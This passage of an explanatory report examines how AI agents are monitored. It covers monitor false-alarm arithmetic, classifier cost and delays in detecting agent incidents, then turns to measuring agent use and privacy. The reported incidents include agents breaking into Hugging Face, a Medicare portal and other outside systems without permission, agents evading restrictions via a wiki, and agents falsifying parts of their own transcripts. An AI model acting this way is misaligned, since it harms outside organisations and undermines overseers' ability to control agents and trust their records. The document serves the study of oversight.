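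In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treats this as permission to overwrite the shared copy of the code. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions but found no solution whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The bank could have similar trouble if an officer tells the agent to finish an application today and the agent takes that as permission to skip a check.

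Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August 2026 that the setting had become the default for new sessions on several paid plans. It also reported a newer test, in which the research company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. This doesn't show that the 17% has fallen, because the two tests used different kinds of cases.

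Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

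### Why most alerts can be false

Even a monitor with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alerts when harmful actions are rare. Suppose that agents at a large company take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with 95% recall flags 95 of the harmful actions. If its false positive rate is 0.5%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of the roughly 5,095 alerts, only 1.9% are real. This percentage is the monitor's precision, the share of flagged actions that are harmful.

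If p is the share of actions that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate, precision is rp/(rp + f(1 − p)). When p is tiny, most alerts are false unless f is also tiny. For half of its alerts to be real, this monitor could raise at most 95 false alarms a day, about one for every 10,500 harmless actions.

The assumed rate of harm may even be too high for some agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 runs, or at most around one in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. No runs outside these tests triggered the highest-severity alert.

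If each of the 5,095 alerts takes five minutes to review, the company needs about 53 people working eight-hour days. Dismissing an alert will be the right decision 98% of the time, which encourages alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after too many alerts. Computer security teams already have this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure that 71% of security-centre staff experience burnout, and say analysts routinely miss critical signals among the false ones.

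Anthropic measured something similar in a study of 1,053 paid software testers. Each worked on coding tasks with an agent that asked for permission, and the researchers replaced one of its requests with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after fifty or more requests they refused only about 5%.

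Anthropic makes the product that did better. The testers weren't risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than at work, and those who reached fifty requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. Still, real users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. So people do examine some of what an agent shows them, and the long stream of small, mostly safe requests seems to wear them down.

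### Adding a second check

A second automatic check can reduce the number of alerts that reach a person. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones. On average, 85.5 of the 95 true alerts and about 100 of the 5,000 false ones would remain.

| | After the first check | After the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 95 | 85.5 |
| Harmless actions flagged | about 5,000 | about 100 |
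| Total alerts | about 5,095 | about 186 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 46% |
| Recall | 95% | 85.5% |

Two people could now review the alerts, nearly half of which would be real. But the monitor would miss 14 or 15 harmful actions a day instead of five.

This calculation optimistically assumes that the two checks make errors independently, so that the second is as accurate on actions flagged by the first as on any others. But a legitimate, odd-looking document that confuses one classifier may well confuse another. If the second check kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 2%, about 1,000 would remain and precision would fall to 8%.

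The published figures for auto mode are fairly close to the example. Its second check kept about 5% of the false positives and 89% of the real cases that the first had caught, even though the same model did both checks. Combining different kinds of classifier may work better. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely in their scores than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier gave better protection than combining the two classifiers.

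It is harder to find out how many harmful actions a monitor misses once it is in use. If the company reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged actions every day, it would find a harmful one about once every ten weeks. This is one reason published recall figures come from small collections of known cases or from artificial cases.

### What two-stage checking costs

A monitor can run a cheap check on every action and an expensive check only on the actions that the cheap one flags. If the cheap check costs c₁, the expensive check costs c₂, and a share q of actions is flagged, the average cost per action is c₁ + q·c₂. This is less than the cost of running the expensive check on everything as long as c₁ is less than (1 − q)·c₂.

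Engineers used this arrangement well before language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images. In that method, a first layer that needed little computation rejected most negative examples, which reserved the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones.

Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related content show how much the arrangement can save. They screen conversations rather than agents' actions, but the cost calculation is the same. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reported that the first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. A year later, Anthropic put the figure for a new version at roughly 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compared the stages in between, taking the cost of their own version of the older design as 100:

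| Design | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the user's messages and the model's answers | 100 |
| One larger classifier that examines both together | 150 |
| A smaller classifier first, then a larger one for about 10% of traffic | 27.8 |
| A linear probe first, then a larger classifier for about 5.5% of traffic | 3.5 |

In the third design, the smaller classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one. The formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, so two-stage checking alone would cut the cost by a little more than half. The cost actually fell much further, from 150 to 27.8, because the engineers also switched to newer models and made other improvements.

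The first stage now accounted for 77% of the total overhead, so flagging fewer conversations would have saved little. The engineers had to use a lighter first check, and they chose a probe. Because a probe adds almost no overhead, the formula becomes roughly 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43. The reported overhead fell by the same proportion.

A relative cost of 3.5% means 3.5% of the original 23.7%, or about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's "roughly 1%". But that figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4, and the same classifiers would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. False alarms also fell, from an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests refused by the first version to 0.05% flagged by the new one.

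A bank shouldn't expect monitoring its agents to take only 1% of the computing they use. OpenAI says its monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing it monitors, though the figure varies substantially between workloads. OpenAI also begins with a check of activations that takes little computing, and uses its more intensive investigators only on what that check flags. The investigators examine tool use, reasoning and whole runs. The system looks for several kinds of misbehaviour, including unauthorised access and data theft, whereas Anthropic's classifiers look for one narrow kind of content in a conversation. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's savings as evidence that monitoring can become affordable, but they acknowledge that most companies haven't made the engineering investment it requires.

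### Should restrictions come first?

Some people object that companies should restrict agents before they consider monitoring them. Companies can withhold permissions or run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can't reach other systems. If a bank doesn't give its agent a payment tool, it never has to review alerts about the agent's payments. The monitor in the example, by contrast, misses more than a tenth of harmful actions even with two checks.

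Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions matter but assume that someone can predict the failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures nobody predicted. This is only partly right. The bank needs to know that payments are dangerous, but it doesn't need to predict why an agent might make a bad one. Withholding the tool prevents the payment whether the cause is a forged document, an error in reasoning or an instruction hidden in an email. Monitors also depend partly on foresight. Anthropic tuned its classifier to catch agents that exceed their instructions or make honest mistakes, because those were the failures for which it had examples.

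Restrictions work poorly for powers an agent needs to do its job. The account-opening agent has to be able to create accounts, and no permission can let it create one for an honest customer but not for a money launderer, so something has to judge each case.

Restrictions also take effort to maintain, and people who find them inconvenient remove them. Anthropic notes that a sandbox needs new configuration for each new capability, and that any task requiring network access breaks the isolation. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules to approve commands automatically, and many of these rules in effect approved any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

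The case for restricting first is stronger if the bank also plans to monitor, because restrictions leave the monitor fewer actions to judge. Suppose that permissions and simple rules make 900,000 of the million daily actions safe enough to skip, and that all 100 harmful actions are among the remaining 100,000. The same monitor, with one check, would raise about 595 alerts instead of 5,095, and its precision would rise from 1.9% to 16%. The benefit depends on choosing the right actions to skip. A failure can begin with a sanctions search for a misspelt name, even though the search itself changes nothing.

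## How quickly have failures of AI agents been noticed?

Several AI companies learned in 2026 that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Nobody had planned these incidents, so they are better evidence about detection in practice than trials in which someone plants harmful actions for a monitor to find. Both times in the table start from the event. Where only the date of disclosure is certain, the time to disclosure is an upper limit on the time to detection.

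| Event | Who noticed | Time to detection | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: an internal Meta agent exposes data | Presumably Meta's staff | About two hours | Unclear |
| From April: Anthropic's models breach outside organisations during tests | Anthropic disclosed it | At most four months | Up to four months (July) |
| May: Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems during a test | Google confirmed it | At most five months | Three to five months (September) |
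| By June: OpenAI's agents post messages on a German wiki | The wiki's moderators | Unclear, but by June | More than two months (September), by outside researchers |
| June 18: an OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | OpenAI, searching old records | At most 54 days (August 12) | 83 days to the agency, 97 to the public |
| June: OpenAI's agents enter a New South Wales government website | OpenAI, searching old records | Three to four months (September 29) | Three to four months (by October 2) |
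| July 11–13: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face | At most five days, and nine for OpenAI to trace it to its own agents | Five days by the victim, ten by OpenAI |

The date of Google's case is the least certain because it comes from a short Ukrainian news item, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*.

### Who noticed, and when

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Hundreds of the agents in those tests took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On July 16, Hugging Face announced an intrusion. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

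Two days after that, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems started a separate investigation. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Only by comparing records did the two companies learn that they were investigating the same attack.

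Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed at the time when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Both later found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. The portal had refused some of the agent's requests, which a monitor can count, but *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that government systems failed to detect the breach. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack prompted the company to search its older training and test records.

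Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12 but didn't write to Services Australia, the agency responsible, until September 10. Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff began to deal with it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

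Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) puts the delay between the breach and the notice at 84 days, counting from June 18 (US time) to September 10 (Australian time). In a single time zone, the delay is 83 days. According to the article, OpenAI says it had wanted to complete its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI still took months to find these events, and it didn't discover the access to the New South Wales website until September 29. It then told the state government within about three days, much faster than it had given notice before. By then Australia's prime minister had complained publicly about the earlier delay.

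People outside the companies sometimes noticed first. Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki, and that about half of the accounts they used had names referring to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June and may have taken them for spam. Independent researchers published an explanation in September.

 

Other researchers then traced similar activity to a teacher's chemistry wiki and to Vanderbilt University's public visitor statistics, according to a second Fortune article (2026).

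### Agents under test and agents at work

Apart from Meta's internal agent, the cases in the table appear to involve models that a developer was still training or testing. They show how quickly a company notices a failure when it has nearly every advantage, since the developer runs the model, tools and computers, holds the records and has no customer's privacy to protect. Even so, OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the Medicare breach.

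These cases can't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the Hugging Face tests ran without some of the safeguards that customers' agents have. OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software its own products use, and found that these could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also reports that the automatic reviewer in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it re-examined. Both results are preliminary and come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its safeguards work.

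There is much less evidence about agents in use. The exposure involving Meta's agent, which was working inside the company, lasted two hours. Another agent pressured a software maintainer, who could hardly have missed it (a later section covers this case). People can evidently notice a failure quickly when it affects someone who is paying attention. These cases don't show how quickly people would notice less visible failures, such as a bank's agent rejecting honest applicants who never complain.

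In many cases, neither the provider nor the deployer has kept a full record of customers' runs, so a search like OpenAI's would be impossible.

### Why OpenAI missed the early signals

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools detected related behaviour three times before the attack on Hugging Face. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a message for other agents on an internal software server, and others soon joined in. About two weeks later, an internal team saw some of this activity, as well as agents using the internet without permission.

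On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using a server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' heavy use made the server unavailable, another alert led investigators to find that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, added protections and resumed its tests on July 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

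The three warnings came about 46, 14 and 6 days before the attack. OpenAI had detected the behaviour but hadn't understood how serious it was. By OpenAI's account, the June responders had identified the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about it in early July. The agents were also taking a hacking test, which probably made the seriousness harder to recognise because suspicious network activity is easy to explain away in such a test.

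OpenAI also writes that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require several specialist teams. The company is now defining which behaviours staff must escalate and who can decide to pause a run, which implies that these rules weren't clear enough before. OpenAI had long monitored models' written reasoning, but mainly in its internal coding agents, which left research runs less closely watched.

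OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but a monitor that catches a known attack is easier to build than one that catches the next attack. The real alert on June 27 also gave two weeks' notice without stopping anything. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run after a serious alert unless they can quickly dismiss it, and this may matter more than the better monitors.

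METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how hard it was to reconstruct what the agents had done, even with access to the records. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and the investigators had around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They didn't examine why OpenAI had missed the signals, which was outside the agreed scope.

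Nobody could read all that, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing, and one didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, and most were missing small parts. Agents had also falsified entries in roughly 7% of them, always in small experiments. METR found no sign of larger falsification but couldn't rule it out. Transcripts are normally the best evidence of what an agent did, but they are weaker evidence if the agent can change them.

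### The cost of searching old records

METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the computing was used for experiments.

OpenAI's own search is far larger. The company says it has to review 50 petabytes of records at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). The bank in the earlier example would need about 80 million days to log that much text. At the reported daily rate, a full year of review would cost OpenAI over $180 million.

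The search has led OpenAI to inform more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* dates that count to September 26 and says the activity took place during training and testing. If the search had cost $500,000 a day for the 45 days before that date, OpenAI would have spent about $225,000 per organisation. The real figure could be quite different, since the daily cost may have changed.

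Some of this expense comes from not examining the runs when they happened. But later searches would be necessary even with good real-time monitoring, because investigators often learn what to look for only after the first serious case. They can then search only the records that were kept.

### Why known incidents can't give a failure rate

The public learns of a failure only if people notice it and disclose it. Suppose agents complete N runs and a share p of them fail. If people notice a share d of the failures and disclose a share s of those, the number of known cases is N × p × d × s. That number alone puts almost no limit on the failure rate p.

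Suppose a million runs produce ten known failures. If people notice half of all failures and disclose half of those, there were 40 failures, or one in every 25,000 runs. If they notice 1% and disclose a tenth of those, there were 10,000, or one in every 100 runs.

Failures that cause no visible damage are especially likely to go unnoticed, because an organisation has little reason to search its logs if everything still works. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

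The number of runs is usually missing too. OpenAI's search is a partial exception, because Information Age reports that it covers billions of test and training runs. Dividing the 100 organisations by the number of runs still wouldn't give a reliable failure rate, because many agents can be involved in an attack on one organisation. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which adds only one to the total. The search was also unfinished, and training runs differ from the tasks that customers give agents.

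In a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The number of incidents may not match a count of organisations, since one incident can affect several organisations or none.

Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. OpenAI has the most rows in the table, but it has also searched very extensively and attracted outside investigators. A company that never looked for failures would have fewer on record. Abdullahi points out in *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* that companies have considerable freedom to decide which behaviour to make public.

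The detection times have a similar bias, because they include only failures that somebody eventually found. If OpenAI finds out next year about another breach that happened in June, the delay will be longer than any in the table, and the average will rise even if monitoring has improved. The delays also depend on when a company decides to look. Without the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI might not have searched its old records in August, and the Medicare breach might still be unknown.

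### Collecting cases from outside

Several organisations collect incidents without waiting for companies to report them. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, mostly based on news coverage, and its editors group them by event. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers news articles about AI incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has also collected publicly reported cases.

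News coverage favours famous companies and striking events. A journalist will report an agent breaking into a government portal, but probably not a bank's agent wrongly rejecting an applicant. An automatic monitor can process far more articles than human editors, but it may count one event several times or merge two events into one. Public reports from users could reveal smaller failures that never reach the news. But users choose which cases to share, and without the agent's trace it is hard to tell a real failure from a misunderstanding or a hoax.

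These collections can also misrepresent trends. OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare and New South Wales sites in June, but a chart of its Australian cases by publication date would show none in June and a cluster in September and October. The cluster would appear because OpenAI had started searching and the press had started paying attention, but it could be misread as a sign that agents had suddenly become more dangerous in September.

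Outside researchers can also miss failures. The people who traced OpenAI's agents in September relied on public pages, such as wiki edits and a university's visitor statistics. They could not have found the same activity if it had been recorded only in a private company's logs.

An independent search can help estimate how much a company has missed. Suppose a company lists 100 affected websites, researchers independently find 20, and 10 sites appear on both lists. The company has found half of the researchers' sites. If it also found half of all affected sites, there are about 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 in total. In practice, both searches would probably find the most conspicuous activity, so the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low.

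Outsiders with access to internal records could do better. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators, including METR, to assess alignment and monitoring in its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR has also called for independent investigations into the causes of serious incidents. In a proposal described by The Decoder, METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

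## How can the use of agents be measured across an economy without spying on users?

Calculating a failure rate from the incidents of 2026 requires knowing how many runs agents complete and what they do in them. Researchers can get some of this information from the tools that developers publish for agents. This public data reveals almost nothing about individual users, but it also reveals little about what agents do. A model provider can learn far more by analysing the text that passes through its own computers, though that text is sensitive because it contains so much information.

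### Counting the tools that developers publish

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that gives an agent one or more tools. A calendar server, for instance, might offer one tool for reading appointments and another for creating them. Developers post thousands of these servers on public websites, where anyone can count them.

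Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. The search produced 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had marked with a star, and entries that didn't clearly describe working tools, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools between them.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, and each server as narrow (it works with one service, say) or general-purpose, like a web browser. It also matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET lists 18,796 tasks, too many for the model to consider at once, so it first chose one of 12 broad categories, then one of about 33 groups within it, then one of about 47 tasks within that group. To estimate the stakes, Stein used an O\*NET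 survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer.

To check the model's labels, people with advanced degrees in machine learning each classified 100 tools or servers without seeing its answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on perception, reasoning or action, 78% on the broad category of work, and 72% on whether a server was general-purpose. Raw agreement can overstate how reliable labels are, because two people who always answered "software" would agree every time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.7 for perception, reasoning or action, but only about 0.3 for the other two labels.

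The finding that action tools grew from 27% to 65% of use therefore depends on the most reliable label. Among servers published by registered companies, action tools' share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the later growth came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together accounted for 18% of tools and 5% of downloads.

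Stein measured use by downloads, with figures from the two main sites that distribute such programs, but could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures. Downloads also don't show how often a server's tools are called. A developer whose test system builds a new virtual computer every night may download the same server thirty times a month, while a company that keeps its own copy may download it once and call it a million times.

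Stein also counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, which complicates the headline figure. If a browser server has twenty tools for clicking and typing and five for reading pages, each download adds twenty uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads. The rise to 65% is good evidence that developers increasingly install servers that let agents change things, but it doesn't show that 65% of what agents do changes anything.

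### A trial with financial regulators

The project included a trial with the UK's financial authorities, and the AI Security Institute has continued the work with the Bank of England. Regulators wanted to know whether agents were starting to make payments by themselves, especially in cryptocurrencies, where payments are harder to reverse and less closely supervised.

Stein found that the number of public servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold increase. Public tools of every kind grew 36-fold over the same period, from about 4,900 to 177,000, so payment tools seem to have grown about as fast as tools in general. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools. The trend towards tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency is probably more useful to a regulator.

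A count of published tools can help the Bank of England choose which companies to interview and what usage data to request, which is how Stein recommends using it. It can't show how much money agents move. The count may also give some advance notice. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did.

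The method may not last. A download of a browser tool doesn't reveal whether the agent uses it to compare hotels or to file a tax return, and such general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Agents may also start writing their own tools as they need them, without publishing them. Stein detected AI help in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. These servers were still published, but they show that AI can already do much of the work of writing a tool.

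### How Clio summarises conversations

A provider has its users' conversations, so it doesn't have to infer use from downloads. The difficulty is learning from millions of conversations without having people read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built to do this, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights.

Suppose a user asks Claude for help with a letter to a bankruptcy court and gives a name, a town and a list of debts. Clio would process the conversation as follows:

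1. A language model answers a set question about the conversation, such as what task the user wants done, with an instruction to leave out private information. The answer might be "help writing a letter about personal debts".
2. Another model converts this answer into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Software groups the embeddings with a method called k-means. It places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
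4. The software discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A model examines a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and short description, again with an instruction to omit private details.
6. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
7. The software arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from "writing assistance" to something narrower.

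The analyst sees the description and size of each group of conversations, but not the conversations themselves. From these, the analyst can discover uses that nobody thought to look for. In one case, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to generate spam for search engines, even though each conversation looked unremarkable by itself.

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Clio sort 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

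### What Anthropic learned about agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) applied this kind of analysis to agents. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. For the agents that other companies build on its models, it examined 998,481 separate tool requests, because it cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same run.

The median Claude Code turn, the time from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic notes that duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a more capable model may finish the same work faster.

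Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people still oversee the agent as they gain experience, but shift from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong.

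That is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Once approvals are automatic, interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent, so some of the increase may be a side effect of the setting. The experienced users were also unusually active and may have differed from casual users from the start. The analysis covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. The product has also changed since then, and auto mode is now the default on several plans.

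Claude rated the risk and autonomy of tool requests from other companies' agents on scales from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant that the action could cause substantial harm. Most requests scored low on risk. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common for the most complex tasks (67% of requests) than for the simplest (87%), although complex tasks might seem to need it more.

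The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is uncertain because Claude did the classifying and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying data by hand. Anthropic validated the labels on internal data where it could. Small error rates matter a lot for rare categories, as they do for a monitor's alerts. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible, more than half of the 0.8% would be mistakes. It could also have missed many irreversible actions.

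Claude's labels can also mislead in more systematic ways. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. If asked about users' attitudes to running, it might decide that someone who wants book recommendations prefers to sit still. If the question asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", the results will exaggerate how often things go wrong. The 94% accuracy in Clio's test doesn't address this problem, because the test involved sorting conversations by topic.

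Anthropic also couldn't tell whether an action was real. An agent might request a financial trade that another program only simulates, and many of the apparent data thefts were probably security tests. Similarly, an agent that seems to act alone may have a person checking its work in software that Anthropic can't see.

Protecting privacy reduced the detail further. Anthropic plotted the average risk of each group of similar requests and left out groups with too few requests or customers. A group with 990 requests at a risk of 1 and ten at a risk of 10 has an average of 1.09, so it looks about as safe as a group with no dangerous requests.

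### Websites and decoys

Websites can also measure agent use by counting requests with a valid agent signature, and a company that carries traffic for many sites could do so across all of them. Any such count is a minimum because it misses unsigned agents. It also measures requests rather than tasks. An agent comparing hotel prices may open 200 pages where a person would open ten, so a website could get most of its traffic from agents even if most of its customers were people.

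A decoy server, which is a computer that looks vulnerable but has no real users, can reveal hostile agents. Anyone who tries to break in is either attacking or testing. Most of these visitors are probably simple automated scripts. The operator can pick out language models by planting an instruction that a script would ignore but a model might follow, then checking which visitors respond and how quickly. This count misses agents that ignore the instruction, as well as attackers who choose their targets carefully and never visit the decoy.

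### How much the source affects the answer

Stein compares several studies of what people use AI for, and the share of software work varies widely between them. Computing and mathematical occupations, which employ about 2% of the world's workers, account for 92% of downloads of MCP tools but 58% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. They account for 52% of the use of Anthropic's models by other companies' software, and 30% of requests to Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity.

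These figures don't necessarily contradict one another, because developers are most likely to download a server, while browser agents attract people who want to shop or do research. But someone with only one of these sources could conclude that agents are almost entirely a programmers' tool, or that most of their use lies elsewhere. An economy-wide figure would require knowing how much activity passes through each channel, which none of these studies measures.

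| Source | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public MCP servers | Published tools, and downloads of some of them | Private tools, and what happens after a download |
| A provider's own agent | Whole sessions, including approvals and interruptions | Other providers' agents and, for Claude Code, most work other than software |
| Requests from other companies' agents | Single tool requests from thousands of customers | How requests fit together, and whether their effects were real |
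| Website traffic | Requests from agents that identify themselves | Agents that look like people, and work inside companies |
| Decoy servers | Attempts to break in | Ordinary use, and carefully targeted attacks |

The bank's account-opening agent illustrates the gaps. Its sanctions search and account tools are private, so they don't appear on GitHub. If the bank rents its model from Anthropic, some of the agent's tool requests may have been among the 998,481, but nothing would show that they came from the same application.

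### The surveillance objection

An agent's records can be more revealing than a chatbot's. A user decides what to type into a chatbot, but an agent with access to a mailbox may read messages from people who never agreed to use AI. The bank's log contains applicants' passports. It also records which officer overrode the agent, how often, and how long each decision took. The bank might collect that information to find out whether staff still check the agent's work, then use it to rank them. Officers who know this may stop overriding the agent, which would harm their working lives and make the log a less reliable measure of whether they check its work.

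Large stores of such records are also worth stealing, and a government can order a company to hand over what it has. A provider's promise not to misuse data is little protection against either, since it binds only the provider. The provider can also learn which industries are adopting agents and which of its customers' products are succeeding, while regulators and the public can't. Chan and colleagues list both privacy and concentration of power as concerns about making agents more visible. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition gives providers a reason to keep usage data to themselves even when publishing it would serve the public.

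Analysing users' conversations can expose them further, even though the provider already has to process the text to run the service. When people had to read conversations one at a time, the volume protected users. At Clio's reported price, analysing a million conversations to answer a question costs about $490. A company that builds such a system to study elder care could use the same software to find everyone who discusses a strike or an abortion.

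Clio's design hides individuals from analysts, but Anthropic banned the accounts behind the spam network, so someone there must have been able to trace a suspicious pattern to particular accounts. Company policy, as well as the software, determines who may do that and for what reasons. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations when they use it to study broad patterns.

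The study of MCP servers largely avoids these problems because it examines tools rather than conversations, although it does use the internet addresses of some downloads to estimate which countries they came from. Public traces are therefore a good place to start, but they can't show how people use agents, so data from providers is still needed.

### Publishing only large groups

The simplest protection is to publish nothing about small groups. If a use is reported only when at least 50 people share it, the description is unlikely to identify any one of them. But a threshold can fail when someone combines several numbers. In an example from Anthropic, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. The software withholds the high-frustration category, but a reader can work out that one user was highly frustrated.

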